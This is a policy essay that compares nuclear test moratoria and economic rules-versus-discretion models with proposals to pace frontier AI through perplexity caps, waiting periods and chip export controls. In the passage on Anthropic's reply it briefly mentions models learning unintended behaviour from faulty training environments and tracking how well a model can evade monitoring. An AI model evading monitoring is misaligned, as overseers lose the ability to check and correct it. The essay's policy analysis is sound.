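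The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961 and carried out 59 nuclear tests before the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. Nobody can organise that many tests in a few weeks, so its laboratories must have kept designing and building devices during the pause. The United States seems to have been less ready, since it carried out only 10 tests that year and did not reach its peak until 1962.

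From 1959 to 1962 the Soviet Union averaged 34.5 tests a year, about the same as its record in 1958, even though it ran no tests for more than half that time. The United States averaged 26.5, roughly half its average for 1957 and 1958. By this crude measure, the Soviet Union fully made up for the pause, but the United States fell well short. Test counts do not measure what the scientists learned, and one large test can be worth more than several small ones.

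There was no rush to test nuclear weapons in 1963 before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The three governments that negotiated the treaty agreed on it in less than two weeks in July, after years of failed talks. The Soviet Union tested nothing that year, and nearly all the American tests were underground, which the treaty allowed. The treaty moved American testing underground more than it reduced it. Both countries had tested heavily in 1962, but each was also responding to the other's tests, so it is hard to say how much of that testing was preparation for a ban.

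France is the clearest case of a country testing nuclear weapons because a ban was coming. It had stopped testing in 1992, but in June 1995 President Chirac announced a last series of up to eight tests, after which France would join the comprehensive ban that diplomats hoped to finish in 1996. France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996, partly to collect data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. Without the treaty, it might have tested later, more slowly, or not at all.

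China is a weaker case. It carried out two tests in 1995 and two in 1996, the last one eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature. But it had averaged about 1.4 tests a year from 1990 to 1994, so most of the four look like a continuation of its existing programme. The treaty may have determined when the programme had to end, and perhaps prompted an extra test or so.

In both 1958 and 1995, the governments that rushed already had nuclear devices to test and knew roughly when testing would have to stop. AI developers could be in the same position if a limit on training had a published start date and a large run was nearly ready. Their rush would be harder to detect, because a training run inside a company's own data centre produces no seismic signal.

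### What piles up during a pause

The Soviet jump in 1961 resembles what critics of an AI pause fear. If developers stop training larger models for a year, they still receive the chips they have ordered, and their researchers still find better ways to train. When the pause ends, they can use all of it at once. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one. What piles up depends on what the rule restricts:

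- A cap on how capable new models may be leaves companies with better methods that they haven't used.
- A cap on the compute that goes into research leaves chips that companies can switch back later.
- A delay before release leaves finished models that the public does not have.

Methods left unused during a pause are a particular worry because a rival could steal them and speed up its own work while the pause slows the developer that invented them.

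The effect of a pause depends on how much development continues during it. Suppose a pause lasts 12 months, and developers keep working at a share *s* of their normal pace without putting the results into use. When the pause ends, the frontier jumps forward by 12*s* months of progress, and the lasting delay is 12(1 − *s*) months. If research continues at three-quarters of its usual speed, the jump is nine months and the lasting delay is three. If it continues at full speed, the model that would have existed at the end of the year arrives roughly on schedule, and the pause has turned a gradual change into a sudden one. Measured by number of tests, the Soviet Union had an *s* of about 1 by the end of 1962.

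A cap on research compute could also end abruptly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips and then move most of those chips away from work that makes models more capable. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on that work and 19% on serving customers. If a 15% cap on that work were imposed and later lifted, the company could more than quadruple its research compute almost overnight, not counting any chips it had bought in the meantime. The cost of dropping customers might slow the switch.

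Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year. They think a year is probably too short and want governments to use it to build something more durable.

Some people conclude that a temporary halt is a mistake. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a "blunder" to stop and then resume in a worse position, and prefers pacing, which means choosing how fast development goes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly wants developers to keep training but take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators checking that they do. Pacing still leaves an overhang, because any rule that holds models below what developers could build leaves some capacity unused, though a gentler rule leaves less.

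In defense of limits, Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time did good. Some limits may also never end, or may loosen gradually, and then there is no jump. The nuclear record offers some support, since the 1963 treaty never lapsed and the superpowers never resumed testing above ground.

Amodei replies that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use because the models of the time were too weak to show how a dangerous one might misbehave. Today's models can show this, and he believes that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This only partly answers the overhang objection, because a sudden jump would bring models that differ from the ones researchers had just studied.

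Another response is to slow the research as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only once it is perhaps nine months old. As AI does more of the research, this would slow progress during the limit and so reduce *s*. Larsen and colleagues would likewise favour a cap on new models much more strongly if it came with measures against the buildup of unused methods. Auditors might find such measures hard to enforce, because a researcher can keep a new method secret more easily than a company can hide chips.

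Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that American companies have room to slow down because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that matters more than a few months' lead in research. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed during the slowdown. Chips that Chinese companies stored before an export ban would also narrow the American compute lead while American companies were relying on it to slow down.

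### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits of this kind in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. The company wants "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people, and wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

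OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a yardstick, called perplexity. Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for doing them well. Perplexity measures the first stage. If the model gave probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to each piece of text that actually came next, over *N* pieces, then

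loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>, and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki suggests that labs agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone.

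Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which the evaluation group METR analysed in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026). Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, six months brings as much improvement as three and a half years did before. If that continues, even a short cap would hold back a large improvement, which would become available when the cap lifted.

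The sample of text is small. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Better methods and AI's own help with research are more likely causes of this acceleration than a developer racing to get ahead of a limit, because it began about five months before the push for limits in late July 2026. That was when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for governments to prepare ways of pacing AI.

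### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have almost the same loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the scores Kaplan used, which come from Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

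| OpenAI model | Capability score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 |
| o1 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, although o3 is the more capable model.

Companies could also cheat easily by changing their training so that loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Nvidia did something comparable, and legal, when it designed the H800 to fall just under the American performance threshold.

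Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The 1963 treaty similarly still allowed underground nuclear tests, but those spread less fallout than the tests it banned. If Kaplan is right, a limit on pretraining would leave companies free to use the more dangerous method.

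Pachocki had already named the proposal's gap outside pretraining as a weakness, and Larsen and colleagues think it may be a serious one. They find it plausible that further reinforcement learning alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a developer would not need to rush before the limit, because it would already have the stockpile of pretrained models it needed. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first standard that others could extend.

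Anthropic also worries that labs under a pretraining limit could spend the time accumulating better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Pachocki expects that a burst of such discoveries could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work, so a limit that year might build up an unusually large overhang.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would include progress from reinforcement learning. None of them directly measures methods a company has discovered but not yet used, although a fast pace of AI research would be a warning that such methods were piling up.

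### Waiting periods, and signs of a rush

Anthropic has proposed a different sort of limit, which restricts how a company uses a model after building it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with speed limits on AI that improves AI. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait.

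Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic is six model generations away from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, if the generations followed one another and nothing else slowed them down.

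A wait of this kind should leave a smaller overhang than a cap, because the company can use the model fully after a few weeks. But if the wait starts when training ends, a company could front-run it by using nearly finished versions of the model for some research before then. Defining "trained" to cover such versions would close this gap. How far a buyer can get ahead of a chip rule depends on similar details.

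The only clear change of schedule so far is a delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A company that expected a binding limit soon and wanted to train before it took effect would have moved pretraining earlier. But the delay is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a binding limit, because Anthropic chose its own restriction and knows it can drop it.

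Companies may also have commercial reasons to support a slower pace. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allows that their support may be sincere, but points out that slowing down would also give the leading labs time to catch up with what their models can already do.

A law with a start date would give a developer with a half-finished large run good reason to complete it before that date. A developer that expected the limit to stay at the level of the best existing model would want to own that model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, then use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the pause began almost at once, American developers would have little time to rush. The Chinese government would have much longer, since it would see the negotiations coming,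 as the nuclear powers did in 1958.

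## When does a fixed rule work better than a flexible one?

While a government keeps a limit under review, buyers and laboratories have reason to guess the next version and act before it arrives. The government could end the guessing by committing to one rule, but it would then have to keep that rule even if AI proved more or less dangerous than expected. Economists have debated this trade-off since 1977, mostly for central banks. None of the models below covers export controls, so applying them to chips takes some extra reasoning.

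### Why governments break good promises

Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people believed that it would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But once houses exist, the best policy is to protect them. People know this in advance, so they build houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees to protect them. The example comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to promise is no longer the best one to carry out once others have made their decisions.

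The result surprised economists because the government in the model shares its citizens' aims and understands the economy. Stokey (2003) remarks in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it is easy to see why people complain about a greedy despot, but here everyone wants the same thing.

Suppose that people act in two periods (*x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>), the government sets a policy *p*<sub>2</sub> in the second, and *S* measures how well society does. A government that decides when the second period arrives chooses *p*<sub>2</sub> so that

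∂S/∂p<sub>2</sub> + (∂S/∂x<sub>2</sub>)(∂x<sub>2</sub>/∂p<sub>2</sub>) = 0

A government that could bind itself beforehand would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x<sub>1</sub>/∂p<sub>2</sub>) × [∂S/∂x<sub>1</sub> + (∂S/∂x<sub>2</sub>)(∂x<sub>2</sub>/∂x<sub>1</sub>)]

This term is the effect of expected policy on what people do in the first period, multiplied by how much those actions matter to society. A government that decides later ignores it, because by then nobody can change *x*<sub>1</sub>. For chips, *x*<sub>1</sub> would be the orders that buyers place before a ban. An official deciding on a ban in May can't change the previous winter's orders, even though those orders depended on what buyers expected officials to do in May.

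Sellers also act on what they expect. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were not investing in new sources because they expected price controls. Nvidia faces a similar risk when it designs a chip to fit the current American threshold, because BIS may move the threshold after the company has paid for the design.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that repeatedly adjusts an investment tax credit. Firms change their behaviour after each adjustment, economists re-estimate that behaviour, and the government adjusts the credit again. In one simulation, the economy improved for two rounds, then declined until it was worse off than if the credit had never changed. In another, the swings grew with each round. BIS and Nvidia have gone through a similar cycle of new thresholds and redesigned chips, though nobody seems to have measured whether each round left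 the controls weaker.

### Can reputation replace a rule?

A government that expects to deal with the same people for years might keep its promises to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, tested this idea with a central bank that gains from surprising people with inflation, for instance because the surprise creates jobs or shrinks the government's debts. Its cost in each period is

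cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − π<sup>e</sup>)

where π is inflation, π<sup>e</sup> is the inflation people expected, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers. A bank that chooses freely takes expectations as given and sets π = b/a. But people foresee this, so there is no surprise and the bank gains nothing from the inflation. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the outcomes are:

| Policy | Inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
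| Break a promise of zero inflation that people believe | 4 | −8 |
| Keep a binding promise of zero | 0 | 0 |
| Choose freely, as people expect | 4 | 8 |

If the bank breaks its promise, people expect the free-choice inflation rate for one period and then trust the bank again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains 8 today and loses 8 next period. Since the bank discounts the future, it would break the promise, so people never believe it. The lowest inflation the bank can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), where *q* is today's value of one unit next period. This is about 0.2 for a patient bank with *q* = 0.9 and about 1.3 for an impatient one with *q* = 0.5.

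Reputation therefore works only in part, and less well for impatient governments. It also fails in this model if everyone knows when the game will end, because in the last period the bank has no future trust to protect. American presidents serve fixed terms, so a president's promise about chip rules depends partly on whether the successor wants to keep it. The strength of the incentive to keep a promise also depends on how long people stay distrustful after a breach, which Barro and Gordon could not say.

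They also considered a central bank whose gain from surprise inflation varies from year to year. In ordinary years, such a bank should hold inflation below what people expect, even though this does some harm, so that it can inflate unexpectedly in an emergency such as a war. By the same logic, if a chip regulator leaves its rules alone in quiet years, buyers are likely to hold smaller reserves when it needs to impose an emergency ban.

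Credibility can also be partial. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2000), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model a central bank that abandons its plan with a fixed probability that the public knows. Their approach suits chip rules, which are rarely certain to last or certain to fall. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues estimate that welfare is much lower when a central bank cannot commit than when it targets inflation.

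### The same problem with tariffs

*Discretionary Trade Policy and Excessive Protection* (Staiger and Tabellini, 1987) applies the argument to a well-meaning government that uses tariffs to help workers hurt by trade, and *Rules versus Discretion in Trade Policy* (Staiger and Tabellini, 1991) develops the model further. When the world price of an imported good falls, workers who make it at home decide whether to move to another industry, which costs some more than others. If the government commits to a tariff before they decide, it takes into account that a high tariff would keep people in a declining industry. If it sets the tariff afterwards, it treats the number of workers who stayed as fixed and chooses a higher tariff to help them. Workers expect this, so more of them stay, and the country ends up with too much protection.

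Staiger and Tabellini looked for this pattern in two kinds of American tariff decision. Presidents granted emergency tariffs after imports had already hurt an industry, and reviewed them every year. The exceptions to the Tokyo Round tariff cuts were settled in 1979 and took effect over as long as eight years, so companies knew them in advance. If commitment matters, the damage a tariff does to production should affect only the Tokyo Round decisions, and the data roughly fit that prediction. Staiger and Tabellini call the results suggestive and far from conclusive. Michael Moore, who commented on the paper, pointed out that ordinary lobbying would also produce higher tariffs where officials have more freedom.

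The other commentator, Richard Clarida, noted that flexibility does not always lead to more protection. If a government wants a tariff to encourage production but producers have already made their decisions, the tariff can no longer help, so the government sets none. Similarly, if buyers stockpile so many chips that a ban would achieve little, officials may drop the ban, which gives buyers another reason to stockpile.

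### How much freedom should officials have?

A flexible policy is useful when officials learn something the rule's drafters could not have known. If the public can see the same information, a rule can refer to it and officials need no discretion. The choice is harder when only officials have the information. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) studied a central bank with private information about the economy. The bank can use that information well or cite it as an excuse for inflation it wants anyway.

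The solution is a cap on inflation. Below the cap the bank does as it likes. The cap should be tighter the stronger the temptation is relative to the value of the private information, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no freedom at all. In the example that Athey and colleagues use, the loss is

½[(U + x − μ)² + (μ − θ)²]

Here *U* is the normal unemployment rate, *x* is expected inflation, μ is the inflation the bank chooses, and θ is its private information, which averages zero. The ideal policy is μ = θ/2. A free bank chooses θ/2 + *U*, so it responds correctly to θ but always sets inflation too high by *U*. Its average loss is *U*²/2 higher than under the ideal policy, while the average loss under fixed zero inflation is higher by a quarter of the variance of θ. The free bank therefore does better than the fixed rule when the variance of θ exceeds 2*U*².

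The simple cap depends on some strong assumptions, including a technical one about how the private information is distributed and another that this period's news does not help predict the next period's. Halac and Yared study the same trade-off for governments whose shocks persist. That seems closer to AI, since a dangerous capability does not usually disappear the following year.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2003), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reached a similar answer for a person who plans to save but will later be tempted to spend, and who also expects to learn something useful, such as how urgently they need the money. The best plan usually sets a minimum for saving and leaves the rest open. They suggest that a cap on government spending could work the same way when politicians value spending more than citizens do.

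In the version with only two possible levels of need, suppose an urgent need makes spending now 1.5 times as valuable as usual. If the tempted person counts future benefits at less than two-thirds of their proper value (1 ÷ 1.5), the plan should leave no choice. If the temptation is milder, the plan should allow more spending in urgent cases. Ambrus and Egorov later corrected part of this result in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showing that the best plan can include deliberately wasting some money. An exception that costs money to use can therefore sometimes work better than either a strict rule or a free choice.

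Susanne Lohmann had proposed something similar for central banks in 1992, as Mihov and Sibert (2002) explain in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts some loss. In ordinary times overruling is not worth the loss, so inflation stays low. In a severe crisis it would be, so the banker gives way first. Lohmann showed that this arrangement works better than appointing an independent banker who shares society's views, or one who is simply stricter.

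Mihov and Sibert object that the result requires the government to choose precisely both the banker's preferences and the cost of overruling the banker. People must also believe that the government would intervene in a crisis and stay out otherwise. British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and a government looking for an excuse could stretch that phrase. "National security" is at least as easy to stretch. Mihov and Sibert prefer a committee whose members serve overlapping terms, because new members have reason to build a reputation for toughness but will still respond to a large enough shock.

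### A promise of stability and a promise of tightening

In all these models, people do what the government wants when they believe its promise, such as keeping wage demands low or moving to a growing industry. With export controls, the effect of belief depends on what the government promises.

If buyers believe that the rule will not change, they have no reason to stockpile, whether the rule allows chip sales or bans them. If sales are permanently allowed, they can buy chips when they need them. If sales are permanently banned, they have no deadline to beat, and no reason to delay buying domestic chips in the hope that the ban will end.

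Buyers who believe the rule will tighten on a set date have reason to buy as much as they can use before then. A more credible announcement produces a stronger rush. The Diffusion Rule's 120 days of notice would have been the worst case if everyone had trusted the rule to take effect. Buyers who doubted it had less reason to hurry, like the simulated importers facing an uncertain tariff.

Credibility helps keep a rule in place but makes it harder to introduce. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might pass rules for taxes and money that take effect only after two years, so that governments could not change policy at will. If such a rule restricted a good that buyers can store, the delay would give them two years to stockpile it.

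A promise of stability can prevent early buying even if buyers don't fully trust it. In the earlier example of a single chip purchase, a buyer who expected a ban to make chips scarce should buy early only if the chance of a ban exceeded one third, so a promise the buyer thinks has an 80% chance of holding would be enough to stop the early order. But companies that reorder regularly, as the importers of the 1990s did, respond to much smaller risks and might keep some reserve under almost any promise.

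### A worked comparison

The following numbers are invented. In each period there is a 0.3 chance that a dangerous use of AI chips emerges in another country. Denying that country chips is then worth 100 to the government. In a quiet period a ban costs it 40, through lost sales and strained relations with allies. The government can choose between three policies:

- A permanent ban yields 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2 on average.
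- Never banning yields 0.
- Banning only in dangerous periods yields 0.3 × 100 = 30 if nobody front-runs.

Flexibility looks far better, but it gives buyers a reason to stockpile, whereas the two fixed rules do not once they are in place. Suppose that front-running destroys a share *s* of the ban's value. It also wastes 5 in every period, dangerous or not, perhaps by diverting chips from other customers. The flexible policy then yields

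30(1 − s) − 5

If front-running destroys half the ban's value, flexibility yields 10 and is still the best policy. If it destroys 80%, flexibility yields 1 and the permanent ban is better. The two policies are equally good when the share destroyed, *s*, is about 0.77. Above 0.83, flexibility is worse than never banning.

The break-even point depends heavily on how likely danger is.

| Chance of danger | Permanent ban | Never ban | Flexible, with no front-running | Flexibility wins if *s* is below |
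|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −26 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 30 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 72 | 0 | 80 | 0.04 |

A flexible rule can tolerate the most front-running and still beat a fixed one when the fixed rules are about equally good, which here means the probability of danger is a little under 0.3. If danger is very likely, a permanent ban is nearly as good as a perfectly timed one, so even slight front-running makes the permanent ban better than the flexible rule.

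In practice *s* depends on how long the ban lasts. If a reserve cancels the ban completely until it runs out, and the ban is equally valuable in every month, then *s* is how long the reserve lasts divided by how long the ban lasts. With Huawei's reported one-year supply of high-bandwidth memory, *s* would be below 0.77 only if the ban lasted at least 16 months. With the 90-day grace period for rented compute, the ban would have to last about four months. Stocks of chipmaking machines and training accelerators are harder to outlast because the equipment keeps working, although growing needs eventually make both inadequate.

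The example leaves out two effects that a real government would have to consider. A permanent ban also prompts a rush to buy chips before it begins, and it pushes the other country to develop its own, which would lower the ban's value every year. A flexible policy may also push the other country to develop its own chips, though less strongly.

### Would a government keep the fixed rule?

The comparison assumes that a government sticks to a fixed rule once it has chosen one. Suppose the government values next period's results at 90% of today's, and that buyers who see it break a promise treat its policy as flexible forever after.

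A promise never to ban chips fails this test. When danger appears, the government gains 100 by breaking the promise. At worst, front-running then destroys the whole value of later bans, and the government loses 5 in every future period. If each period counts 90% as much as the one before, those losses are worth 45 today, less than half the gain. Buyers can work this out too, so they would not believe the promise unless something other than reputation held the government to it.

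The permanent ban is slightly easier to keep. Lifting it in a quiet period saves 40 at once, after which the government gets the flexible policy's results each period instead of 2. Fear of losing its reputation would stop the government from lifting the ban only if front-running would destroy more than about 91% of a later ban's value. This may partly explain why the American government reopened sales of the H20 and the H200. Its concerns about rare earths and Nvidia's sales were immediate, while any loss of credibility would come later.

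*Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers* argues that even a tough policymaker may devalue the currency if unemployment gets too high. A promise about chips similarly depends on events as well as on the policymaker's character. A president committed to free trade might still ban chip exports after a serious AI-enabled attack.

Lohmann's idea keeps some flexibility by making the rule costly to change. Suppose that in four out of ten quiet periods officials would also like to ban chips as a bargaining tool, for a net gain of 30. The probability of a ban would then be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, above the one-third threshold in the earlier purchase example, so that buyer would stockpile. If changing the rule cost officials 50 in effort and embarrassment, they would still ban chips in response to a danger, when acting is worth 100, but no longer for bargaining. The probability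 would fall to 0.3, and the buyer would wait. Mihov and Sibert object that the cost has to be just right. In this example, a cost above 100 would stop the justified bans too.

### What a surprise ban costs later

A government can avoid a rush to stockpile by giving no notice of a ban. In the example, the first surprise ban is worth the full 100. Suppose that with notice, buyers stock up only after the announcement, which destroys half the ban's value and wastes another 5. The ban would then be worth 45, which is 55 less than the surprise ban.

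But buyers who have seen one surprise have reason to hold reserves all the time. Announced bans would bring the government 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 per period on average. Bans that buyers have learned to expect at any moment would bring 30(1 − *s*) − 5, where *s* is the share of a ban's value that standing reserves destroy. If they destroy half, that is 10, and the government loses 3.5 per period, or about 32 in present value, so the surprise still leaves it better off. If they destroy 80%, the loss is about 113 in present value and the surprise leaves the government worse off. It breaks even when standing reserves destroy about 59%.

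In Barro and Gordon's model, the central bank cannot keep surprising people, because they adjust their expectations fully and at no cost. Chip buyers can only partly prepare for a ban, because they need money and a seller, and the chips they stockpile age. This suggests that surprise chip bans, unlike surprise inflation, could remain partly effective indefinitely.

The H20 halt in April 2025 shows the advantages and drawbacks of a flexible rule. It denied Chinese companies most of the H20s they had reportedly ordered. But it may also have encouraged their outsized orders for a legal Nvidia card in late 2026, although shortages explain much of those orders. The halt also left Nvidia holding chips it had designed to be legal, which gave the company a reason to be wary.

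### Does fast-moving AI risk call for flexibility?

The strongest argument for flexible rules is that nobody knows how dangerous AI will be in two years. In the table, "never ban" is the better fixed rule when the chance of danger is 0.1 but a serious mistake when it is 0.5. Progress can also speed up suddenly, as it did in 2026 by OpenAI's own measure. A threshold written for one generation of models or chips could soon restrict harmless products or miss dangerous ones.

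*Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) formalises this argument. In most models, a government chooses once between a rule and flexibility. In this one, it can wait and commit later, so committing today gives up a real option, much as buying a chip does. In the paper's example, a government that could choose only once would always pick the rule. When it can wait, it prefers to stay flexible 30% of the time, in the periods with the largest economic shocks. Raising the variance of the shocks by a tenth increases that share to about 35%. The same reasoning also favours keeping an existing rule, since abandoning it is hard to undo.

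In their model, however, a government that expects to prefer the rule on average eventually commits to it, and the chance that it is still waiting after five years is under 1%. The model also leaves out front-running, which would increase the loss from each year of waiting.

BIS chose flexibility when it left later years' quotas out of the Diffusion Rule, as did OpenAI with its evolving limits. The Export Control Reform Act's requirement for predictable rules and Amodei's proposal to write waiting periods into law lean toward fixed rules.

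The people who write rules have their own interests, though critics of officials' discretion tend to compare it with an ideal rule. Clarida often hears, and sometimes makes, the argument that a president is harder for a single industry to capture than the congressional committee chairs who would write the rules. Moore doubted that Congress limited the president's discretion over trade in 1988 to commit to lower tariffs. He thought Congress was more likely seeking trade protection indirectly. Senators who want Congress to review chip licences may likewise want stricter controls more than stable ones.

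By Athey and colleagues' test, flexibility is worth most when officials know things about AI risk that they cannot publish, such as intelligence about a military programme or a company's confidential test results, and least when they are tempted to use the same power for other purposes. The 15% share of H20 sales and the bargaining over rare earths suggest that officials do face this temptation. Because the government has been tempted both to loosen the rules for a deal and to tighten them without notice, a rule that limits changes in only one direction would not be enough.

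If everyone could see the danger, the rule could name the evidence that would trigger a ban, and officials would need little discretion. But buyers would watch the same evidence and start ordering as it approached the trigger. How much they could buy would depend on how fast AI was improving. Factories need months to fill new orders, so if the trigger went from distant to imminent within a few weeks, buyers could get little beyond what sellers already had in stock.

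## How can a rule be designed to set off less stockpiling?

Announcing a ban in advance gives buyers time to stockpile, but it also lets companies point out mistakes in the rule and lets allies join it. Governments have tried several ways to keep these benefits while limiting stockpiling, mostly in environmental and tax law.

### What three months' notice costs

Suppose buyers buy 10 chips a month and the US government wants to stop them. Over 27 months, an immediate ban blocks 270 chips. If the government instead announces the ban three months ahead and buyers triple their purchases in that time, they get 90 chips before it starts, so the ban blocks 180 over the same 27 months, a third fewer.

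Buyers would have bought 30 of those 90 chips in the three months anyway, so the delay would let that many through before the rule took effect even if nobody hurried. The other 60 are stockpiling, which better design can prevent.

At the usual rate, those 60 chips last six months, so if the government lifts the ban within six months of its start, the ban has blocked nothing. If the ban lasts five years, the same notice reduces the number of chips it blocks by 90 out of 600, or 15%.

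The tripling is an assumption, and it depends on sellers as much as buyers. In early 2025 Chinese firms reportedly ordered H20s at nearly four times the rate they had bought Nvidia's products the year before, but deliveries that quarter were only about 8% above the previous year's average. If deliveries can rise by only a tenth, buyers get 33 chips during three months' notice, nearly all of which they would have bought anyway. Notice therefore adds least to stockpiles when the seller is already sold out and most when its warehouses are full.

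### What notice buys

Public comment can improve a rule. After public comment, BIS shortened the list of goods in its 2007 controls on China, and the year of notice seems to have set off little early buying. The revision seems to have been worth that small amount of early buying, though some of the companies that commented were presumably protecting their sales.

In the example, a rule that follows three months' notice blocks a third fewer chips, so it has to be worth one and a half times as much per blocked chip to make up for the loss. Fixing a loophole might achieve that, but adjusting a few definitions probably would not.

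Waiting for allies to join a ban can block more goods than acting immediately. If the United States acts alone and foreign suppliers replace a share *f* of the blocked goods, an immediate ban blocks only 270(1 − *f*). A ban that allies join after three months' notice blocks 180, which is more when *f* is above one third. Japanese and Dutch companies sell many chipmaking tools that compete with American ones, so waiting could easily block more of those tools. The case for waiting is much weaker for Nvidia's best accelerators, because no ally makes a close rival.

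Advance notice also gives a rule's opponents time to fight it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Anyone who thought the rule was a mistake would see the 120 days of notice as useful.

A government can give long notice of compliance duties and very little notice of limits on purchases, even within one rule. Companies need time to check customers and rewrite contracts, and they can't avoid such duties by acting early. According to JD Supra (2025), BIS delayed some of the Diffusion Rule's security requirements for data centres until January 2026, eight months after the main compliance date.

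### Who got time under the November 2026 rule?

BIS came close to doing this in its rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS filed it. Buying at triple the usual rate, buyers in the example could get about 3 chips in those three days.

| Who | Time to adjust |
|---|---|
| Exporter making a new sale that needs a licence | none after 19 November |
| Exporter with a qualifying shipment already on its way | 30 days |
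| Data centre already supplying large volumes of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies | 90 days to obtain a licence |
| Data centre that starts doing so later | none; it needs a licence first |
| Anyone who wants to comment | 60 days, until 19 January 2027 |

Press accounts disagree about what the 90 days apply to. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales get 90 days. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the whole rule takes effect in 90 days. Under either account, the rule would have created a three-month window for buying chips, like the one in the example.

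The legal text gives the time to neither group. In it, BIS says that data centres that were supplying the compute before the rule's publication must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports this correctly. Because a centre must obtain the licence by the deadline, not just apply for it, one that applies in time may still miss the deadline if officials are slow.

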